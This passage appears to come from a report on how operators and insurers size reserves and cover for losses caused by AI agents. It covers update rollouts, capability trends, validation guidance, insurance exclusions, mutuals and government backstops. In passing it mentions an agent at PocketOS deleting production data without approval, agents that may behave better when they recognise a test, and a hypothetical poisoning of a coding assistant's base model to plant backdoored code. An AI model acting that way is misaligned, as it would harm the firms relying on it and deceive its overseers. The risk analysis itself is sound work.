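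**Reach.** The operator can use version logs from any routine update to check how quickly a faulty one would spread. The faulty-update scenario assumes that deployments take 24 hours on average to install an update, which implies that 28% have it after eight hours. Suppose the logs show that 50% have it by then. The average would then be about 11.5 hours, an update withdrawn after 22 hours would reach 85% of deployments instead of 60%, and the scenario would cost $21m instead of $15m. Small faults also help to test the assumption that every exposed agent does damage. If a harmless formatting error reaches 600 deployments and appears in 90, the operator has one observed rate, 15%, though a destructive fault could have a different trigger and so a different rate.

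**Drills** can replace guesses about how quickly staff react with measurements. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require chaos testing, where applicable, in which part of a system is deliberately broken to see how the rest performs. An operator could plant a marked, harmless fault in a copy of its systems and time how long staff take to detect and block it. If five drills took 9, 14, 18, 30 and 41 hours, the average would be about 22 hours, as the scenario assumes, but the same faulty update would cost $7.8m in the fastest case and $20.5m in the slowest. Staff who expect a drill will probably react faster than usual, so some drills should be unannounced and held at weekends.

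The operator should write down each prediction before the period starts. Otherwise it will be easy to explain away a bad result as a special case.

### How quickly past losses go out of date

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^3.3, or roughly tenfold, each year.

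The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% change either way would still mean that horizons grow eightfold to thirteenfold a year. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

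A tenfold increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so this matters less for current models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

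Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projection from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). An operator can check its logs to see which tasks its own agents complete, so it doesn't have to settle this dispute.

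None of these figures is a failure rate. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The horizon also doesn't measure losses. An agent can fail a task without causing a loss, for example by giving up and asking for help, or it can finish the task but delete something along the way.

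METR also expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each taking more work to fix. The same could happen to losses. For the ordinary part of the example, at a tail index of 1.5:

| Next year's losses | Ordinary part of the reserve |
|---|---|
| 50, same sizes | $6.1m |
| 25, same sizes | $3.7m |
| 25, each three times as large | $11.0m |

An operator that noticed only the halved frequency would cut this part of its reserve by 40% when it should raise it by 80%. The incident-to-usage index has the same limitation, because it counts incidents without measuring their cost.

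Last year's data on repair costs, asset values and permissions remains useful after a model change because these depend on the operator. Failure rates and types of error depend on the model, so older losses should count for less when estimating them. One option is to halve the weight of each loss every 3.6 months to match the pace of capability growth, although there is no evidence that losses go out of date at that speed. With 50 losses a year, the operator would never have the equivalent of more than about 43 equally weighted losses, however long it kept records, so its estimate of the tail index would stay about as uncertain as it was after the first year.

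### Triggers for recalculation

An annual review is too slow for systems that change several times a year. Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version of the base model as a reason to validate again, because it can change the chance of failure, the severity and the reach all at once. They say the same of a changed prompt or tool. The table starts from the central figure of $25m, which includes the allowance for an uncertain tail index:

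| Trigger | What to change | Example | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Failure rates and the weight of old losses | Only 25 of the last 50 losses remain relevant | $33m |
| Wider permissions | Exposed deployments and the largest possible loss | 60% can alter production systems, up from 50% | $28m |
| Higher volume | Frequency | Tasks double | $33m |
| Near miss | The rate of that event and the safeguards assumed to stop it | Shared fault expected once in 20 years, not once in 100 | $25m |
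| Legal ruling | The cost of each failure, including open claims | All costs rise by half | $37.5m |

The figure depends on how volume grows. Doubling the tasks done by the same 1,000 deployments raises only the ordinary part. Doubling the number of deployments also doubles the shared-fault part to $30m, which brings the total to about $48m.

The near miss raises the provision by $600,000 and lowers the capital by the same amount. The total doesn't change because the calculation already includes the shared fault at full cost. But once the rate of shared faults passes about one in ten years, the chance of two in the same year exceeds 0.5%, and the reserve has to cover both.

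Nagaraj and Lee also recommend revising the reserve when a new class of attack appears, because a reserve can allow only for attacks that somebody has thought of. The operator should add a scenario for the new attack even if its own agents have not yet suffered it.

Developers may release ten updates a year, and a full review each time would be expensive. If the operator has recorded its inputs, it can change one and recalculate the total in minutes, and keep the full review for major versions and large changes in permissions. It can also set its systems to alert whoever is responsible for the reserve when a model version or a credential changes, because the engineers who make the change may not think to mention it.

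### Signs of a bad reserve

When a reserve falls after a few quiet months, the cause is probably luck rather than lower risk. Even at a tail index of 1.2, the example would have no loss above $200,000 in one year out of four. An index fitted after such a year will tend to be too high, which makes the reserve too low. As with expert judgement, only a tested control or a real fall in exposure should lower the reserve.

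The operator should also worry if most of the total depends on one fitted parameter. A quick check is to remove the largest loss, refit the distribution and see how much the total changes.

Diversification credit needs an owner who can explain the evidence for it. If nobody can, the operator should go back to simple addition.

Managers with a budget to meet have a reason to prefer the model that gives the lowest figure, and they can choose it without falsifying anything. Suppose a firm has three equally good estimates of the tail index, with independent errors, and always uses the highest, which gives the lowest figure. If the true index is 1.5, the firm will use about 1.68 on average. The ordinary part would then be about $3.7m instead of $6.1m. Keeping a record of the rejected models and their results makes this habit visible.

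### Independent validation

An outside check makes this kind of selection harder, and US bank regulators have long asked for one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", a critical review by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed.

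Under the guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as conditions change. The comparison with outcomes also applies to expert judgement, on which an agent reserve relies heavily. If a vendor keeps a model's code secret, the bank buying it should still find out how the model works and whether it stays accurate. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation is complete, with controls such as limits on its use.

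The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover the agents themselves, but a statistical model that a bank uses to size a reserve against the agents' losses would still fit the definition of a model. The $15m floor probably would not, because the definition excludes simple arithmetic. Somebody should still check it, since a wrong count of exposed deployments would directly change the reserve.

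In April the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI. Under the framework (OCC, 2026), uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation, even if the technology is simple. A basic agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that banks may test how they would contain and recover from a failure.

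The OCC's framework creates no new duties for banks and does not require them to add up AI risk across their business. This omission matters most for agents that share a base model. Nagaraj and Lee would give a group of such agents no diversification credit.

Nagaraj and Lee also adapt effective challenge to agents. They say reviewers need the skill to break the agent's safeguards, independence from the team deploying it and the authority to stop the deployment. They would reward reviewers for finding attacks that take little effort and work broadly, because real attackers are more likely to use those than the most extreme attack. The tests should include realistic tasks that are new to the agent, in case it behaves better when it recognises a test.

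A second analyst should estimate the reserve from the raw loss records and the inventory without knowing the first analyst's answer. In the example, the second analyst might reasonably reach $4m or $12m for the ordinary part by choosing a different threshold or prior. It would be more worrying if the two analysts disagreed on how many deployments can alter production systems, because only one count can be correct. Redoing the arithmetic by hand for a few cases would also catch slips like the one in the worked example by Xu and colleagues.

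A small operator that can't afford a separate validation team could hire an actuary for a few days or exchange reviews with another firm, as long as the reviewer gains nothing from a lower figure.

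## Losses too large or too irreversible for a reserve

The $25m reserve in the example would not cover a fault in a base model that cost thousands of firms $2m each. Insurers have responded to losses of that size mainly by limiting what they promise to pay. Some researchers argue that holding capital is the wrong way to deal with irreversible harm. The alternatives are to prevent the loss, share it among many firms or leave it to the government.

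### What insurers cover and exclude

Many US general liability policies use standard wording from ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional ISO clauses on generative AI:

| Clause | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
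| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, probably because they plan to adopt them. Standard general liability wording does not count electronic data as property, so the clauses would change little for a firm in PocketOS's position. They matter more for a firm whose agent controls machinery or publishes false statements about someone.

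W.R. Berkley's exclusion is broader. Afroze (2026) reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that it applies to policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties, and that AIG and Great American followed with similar moves.

Most cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Rooprai and Saini found that these insurers were mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, still pays when an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. Some insurers already exclude large outages at model providers, but Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can't enforce an exclusion for upstream failures without logs showing where the fault began.

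Many firms therefore can't tell whether they have cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market in which most insurers' wording does not mention AI. Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so she has an interest in the gap. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a broker that makes money by placing insurance, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion would cause "real confusion and uncertainty". He also described claims so far as very limited.

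A small market sells cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers emphasise different risks:

| Main emphasis | Insurers |
|---|---|
| A model performs worse than promised | Munich Re |
| False outputs and wider AI liability | Armilla, parts of the Lloyd's market |
| Intellectual property and technology errors | Tokio Marine Kiln, CFC |
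| Autonomous systems | Apollo ibott |
| Deepfakes and AI-enabled attacks | Coalition |

Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound because the comparison records what insurers say in public, and a contract may cover less than the product page suggests.

Insurance limits in the tens of millions of dollars would be enough for the operator in the example, if the policy wording fitted its losses, but they are far too low for a large developer. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face. Trout and colleagues think that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market.

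### A ceiling without a probability

An insurer can limit its exposure to an event even if it has no idea how likely the event is. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrated this in August 2026 with a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each policy costs $15,000 a year and has a $2m limit, so annual premiums total $150m. About 200 customers a year suffer an ordinary incident costing $250,000. The expected loss of $50m a year is a sound estimate because the insurer has years of data on such claims.

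Suppose an insurer has 4,000 customers who use the same AI coding assistant, each with a policy that pays up to $2m. Someone then poisons the assistant's base model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so the insurer can't estimate its probability from past losses. But it can still calculate the most it could have to pay, which is 4,000 times $2m, or $8bn.

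Nobody would hold 53 years of premiums in reserve, but the ceiling is useful because it shows that the contract needs to change. Gen Re's solution is a sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source, which lowers the ceiling to $400m. With the $50m of ordinary losses, the year's total is $450m, or 300% of premiums.

That percentage matters because most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses. Gen Re notes that many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at about 300% of the premiums it receives. Suppose the insurer passes on half its business:

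| | $2m limit | $100,000 sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total claims | about $8.05bn | $450m |
| Reinsurer pays | $225m | $225m |
| Insurer pays | about $7.8bn | $225m |

Without the sub-limit, the insurer would have reinsurance for half its business and still bear 97% of the loss.

The $400m figure depends on the insurer having a complete list of who uses the assistant. If another 2,000 customers relied on it through a supplier, the ceiling would be $600m. Even without a list, the ceiling could not exceed $1bn (10,000 × $100,000), provided that the sub-limit applies. The contract therefore has to define a shared event clearly. A model clause for the cyber industry does this by counting affected external computer systems, with a suggested minimum of five.

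The sub-limit does nothing for customers. If each of the 4,000 lost $2m, they would have to find $7.6bn themselves.

### The argument against capital for agent harm

Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital suits bank losses because those losses have properties that harm caused by agents lacks. For example, a bank can add the loss on a bad loan to a trading loss because both are in dollars. An agent might leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit, and say that choosing a conversion rate means making a value judgement that the resulting number hides.

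Unlike safeguards, capital is also interchangeable, since a dollar held for one loss can pay for another. An operator can't use spare review capacity to restore a deleted file, and a kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure risk by the combinations of safeguards that would make a deployment acceptable, not by a single amount.

One argument is that money cannot undo the leak of a dataset. On this view, only prevention works against irreversible harm, which means making the harmful action impossible for the agent to take.

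They support this with a lower bound on expected shortfall (ES). Their model divides an agent's financial losses into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part. Review and rollback can shrink the recoverable part almost to nothing but don't affect the catastrophic part. Without prevention:

ES ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ))

In the paper's illustrative case, each session has a 0.59% chance of a catastrophe, which costs at least $50,000. At a 99% confidence level, expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions. Catastrophes make up 59% of those sessions, so the ES is at least about $30,000. The operator accepts an ES of only $2,500, so no amount of review or rollback is enough. The paper's simulation puts the ES at about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The cheapest acceptable design removes about 99% of the agent's ability to cause a catastrophe.

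The bound rests on the assumption that review cannot intercept a catastrophic action. That was true at PocketOS, where nobody had to approve the deletion, but it would be false for a payment that waits a day for approval. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the bound falls by whatever share of these actions review stops. On their figures, review would have to stop 98.3% of catastrophic actions to lower the bound from $148,000 to $2,500. A clerk who approves hundreds of requests a day may well miss more than one catastrophic action in 60.

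The bound shows that prevention can succeed where review fails, but not that capital is useless. A firm could accept the $148,000 risk and hold funds against it. The case against capital therefore depends on the arguments about units, interchangeability and reversibility.

### Paying for harm that money cannot repair

Courts put a dollar figure on deaths and injuries, and liability insurers pay it. The figure is what the operator owes, even though it doesn't measure what the victim lost. The exchange rate that Nagaraj and Lee object to contains a value judgement, but courts and legislatures make that judgement whether or not the operator has a reserve.

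Workers' compensation shows that such payments can also encourage prevention. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries. The payments could not restore a lost hand, but they gave employers and their insurers a reason to make machinery safer. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits better technology and safety practices, and says insurers' inspectors and engineers played a part. The Depression and World War II also changed American industry in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurance.

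An operator's incentive to make an agent safer depends on how the insurer sets its premiums. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance a year of causing $10m of irreversible harm. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $100,000 a year. If removing one of the agent's permissions cut the chance to 0.1%, the premium would fall to $10,000, and the operator would gain if removing it cost less than $90,000 a year. If the insurer charged every customer the same premium, removing the permission would not reduce what the operator pays for insurance.

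This incentive is too weak when courts award less than the harm done, or when victims cannot prove which agent caused it. Money also cannot compensate for the most extreme losses. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but think that covering smaller, related risks may help to control that risk.

If an agent can do irreversible damage, the operator should remove that ability where possible and hold a reserve for the claims that could still arise. For some actions, Nagaraj and Lee's rule that the agent should not be able to take them at all is better than setting any price on them.

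### Reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and mutuals

Catastrophe bonds can provide money beyond the caps in reinsurance contracts. Investors pay the full amount at the start, earn interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is already in an account, so the bond avoids the problem UBS had when its guarantors weakened as its losses grew. Setting aside the full amount also makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some researchers hope to infer from bond prices how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know much more than investors and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

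A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Afroze proposes AI mutuals modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share large claims in layers, and Afroze suggests similar layers for AI:

| Who pays | Shipping clubs | Afroze's AI pools |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own club or pool | Up to $10m | Up to $50m |
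| All clubs or pools together | Above $10m | $50m to $500m |
| Outside reinsurance | Up to $3.1bn | Above $500m |
| Further payments by members | Up to about $9bn | Not specified |

Finance, healthcare and human resources would each have a separate pool. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as 10,000 AI employment decisions a year. Victims could claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from negligent members.

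The shipping comparison has a serious weakness because firms in all three AI pools may use the same base model. One defect could then produce claims in every pool at once, leaving no unaffected pool to share the losses, whereas a collision in one ocean does not cause collisions elsewhere. Sharing uncapped losses can even increase risk when their mean is infinite.

Trout and colleagues suggest a smaller mutual for frontier developers. If five developers shared a $10bn loss equally, each would pay $2bn, which might save the one that caused it. Sharing would help much less if the same attack succeeded against all five.

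Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for a mutual mainly on the grounds that members who pay for one another's disasters have a reason to inspect one another. He does not claim that pooling works well for such risks. His example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear power industry's mutual, whose members must join an institute that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

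### How the US shares nuclear and terrorism losses

Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could absorb AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They expect governments to provide most of the money for larger losses. They base this partly on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of a US nuclear accident into layers.

Private insurance pays the first $500m or so of claims from a US reactor accident. The owners of all US reactors then share the next layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13bn. A 2023 inflation adjustment raised each reactor's maximum contribution to about $158m, so 95 reactors would now provide about $15bn. Owners pay only after an accident, and no more than about $25m per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years.

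Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the law caps liability at the most insurance available to the industry. The government layer is less certain than the other two because Congress has promised to consider further compensation above the cap but has not fixed an amount. The international scheme under the Paris Convention does specify amounts of public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700m from private insurance, €500m from the national government and €300m from participating states together.

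In terrorism insurance, by contrast, the government stepped in after a disaster. Insurers lost $32.5bn in the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Trout, and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks often required that cover for loans.

Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 and renewed it in 2019, through the end of 2027. The government shares losses from a certified attack once the industry's total exceeds $200m. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance covered, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. Total payments under the scheme are capped at $100bn a year.

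For example, an insurer with $500m of relevant premiums has a deductible of $100m. If it lost $600m, the government would pay $400m (80% of the $500m above the deductible), and the insurer would pay $200m.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can later recover some of its costs through charges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first and the government has made a modest net income from fees.

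The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for base models because there are so few large developers. Five developers paying $158m each would raise only $790m. To match the $15bn layer, each would have to pay $3bn, possibly just after the event had damaged its business.

Trout's 2024 proposal takes three features from nuclear law. Liability for AI catastrophes would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It would be exclusive to the developer, so insurers would not have to cover every company in the supply chain for the same event. It would also be capped, at a level well above what developers could pay from their own funds. Trout argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200bn would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

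*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover losses that private insurers cannot, in return for a fee from developers on each large training run. The fee would depend on estimated risk. Nuclear operators once paid similar fees based on a plant's maximum power output, which did not reward them for running it safely. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the chance of various disasters and predict one another's answers. To encourage honesty, they would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted.

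Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The method also works only if most respondents expect the others to answer honestly, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Nobody could check the resulting price against a record of disasters.

### Firms that owe more than they have

A firm can lose no more than its assets, so it has too little reason to prevent a larger loss. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $20m has a 1% chance a year of causing $100m of harm. The expected harm is $1m a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $200,000. A safeguard that removes the risk for $500,000 a year would be worth its cost to society but not to the firm.

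Compulsory insurance for the full $100m would lead the firm to buy the safeguard, because a risk-based premium would be about $1m without it and almost nothing with it. Victims could also collect from the insurer.

Trout also argues for making developers insure because the developer most willing to race ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance makes that developer pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. Requiring every developer to buy cover also keeps the safest firms in the pool, and their departure would raise premiums for the rest.

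The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes instead that courts award extra damages for smaller harms that suggest a risk of an uninsurable disaster, so that a developer would pay while it still could. Trout objects that courts would find it hard to estimate the connection between the smaller harms and the risk of disaster, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer.

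Insurance can create moral hazard, because an insured firm may take more risks when someone else will pay. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Trout replies that insurance can still help when firms were already taking too little care. In the example above, a policy could leave the first $20m of any loss with the firm. The firm would then have as much to lose as before, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards because it would cover the other $80m. Even a crude premium based on the scale of use would discourage excessive activity, though it would not reward a firm for being careful.

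An insurance requirement sized for the largest developers could keep smaller ones out. Trout answers that the industry tends towards a few large firms anyway. That may be true of base models, but it doesn't address the many small companies that build or run agents. A fairer rule would tie the required cover to what an agent can access. Large companies can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. A captive may meet a legal requirement, but it doesn't bring in an independent inspector.

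A certificate showing $10m of cover gives false assurance if the policy pays only $500,000 for AI losses and excludes failures at the model provider. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A compulsory insurance law would therefore have to specify which losses the policy must cover, as well as the amount. Insurers may also spend money on avoiding liability instead of preventing harm. Trout describes cyber cases in which lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

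Recent laws have dealt more with disclosure and liability than with whether firms can pay for the harm they cause. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires major developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers, but does not require insurance. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable for some harm that defective products cause to individuals, even without proof of negligence. It does not require insurance either, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable firm is insolvent.
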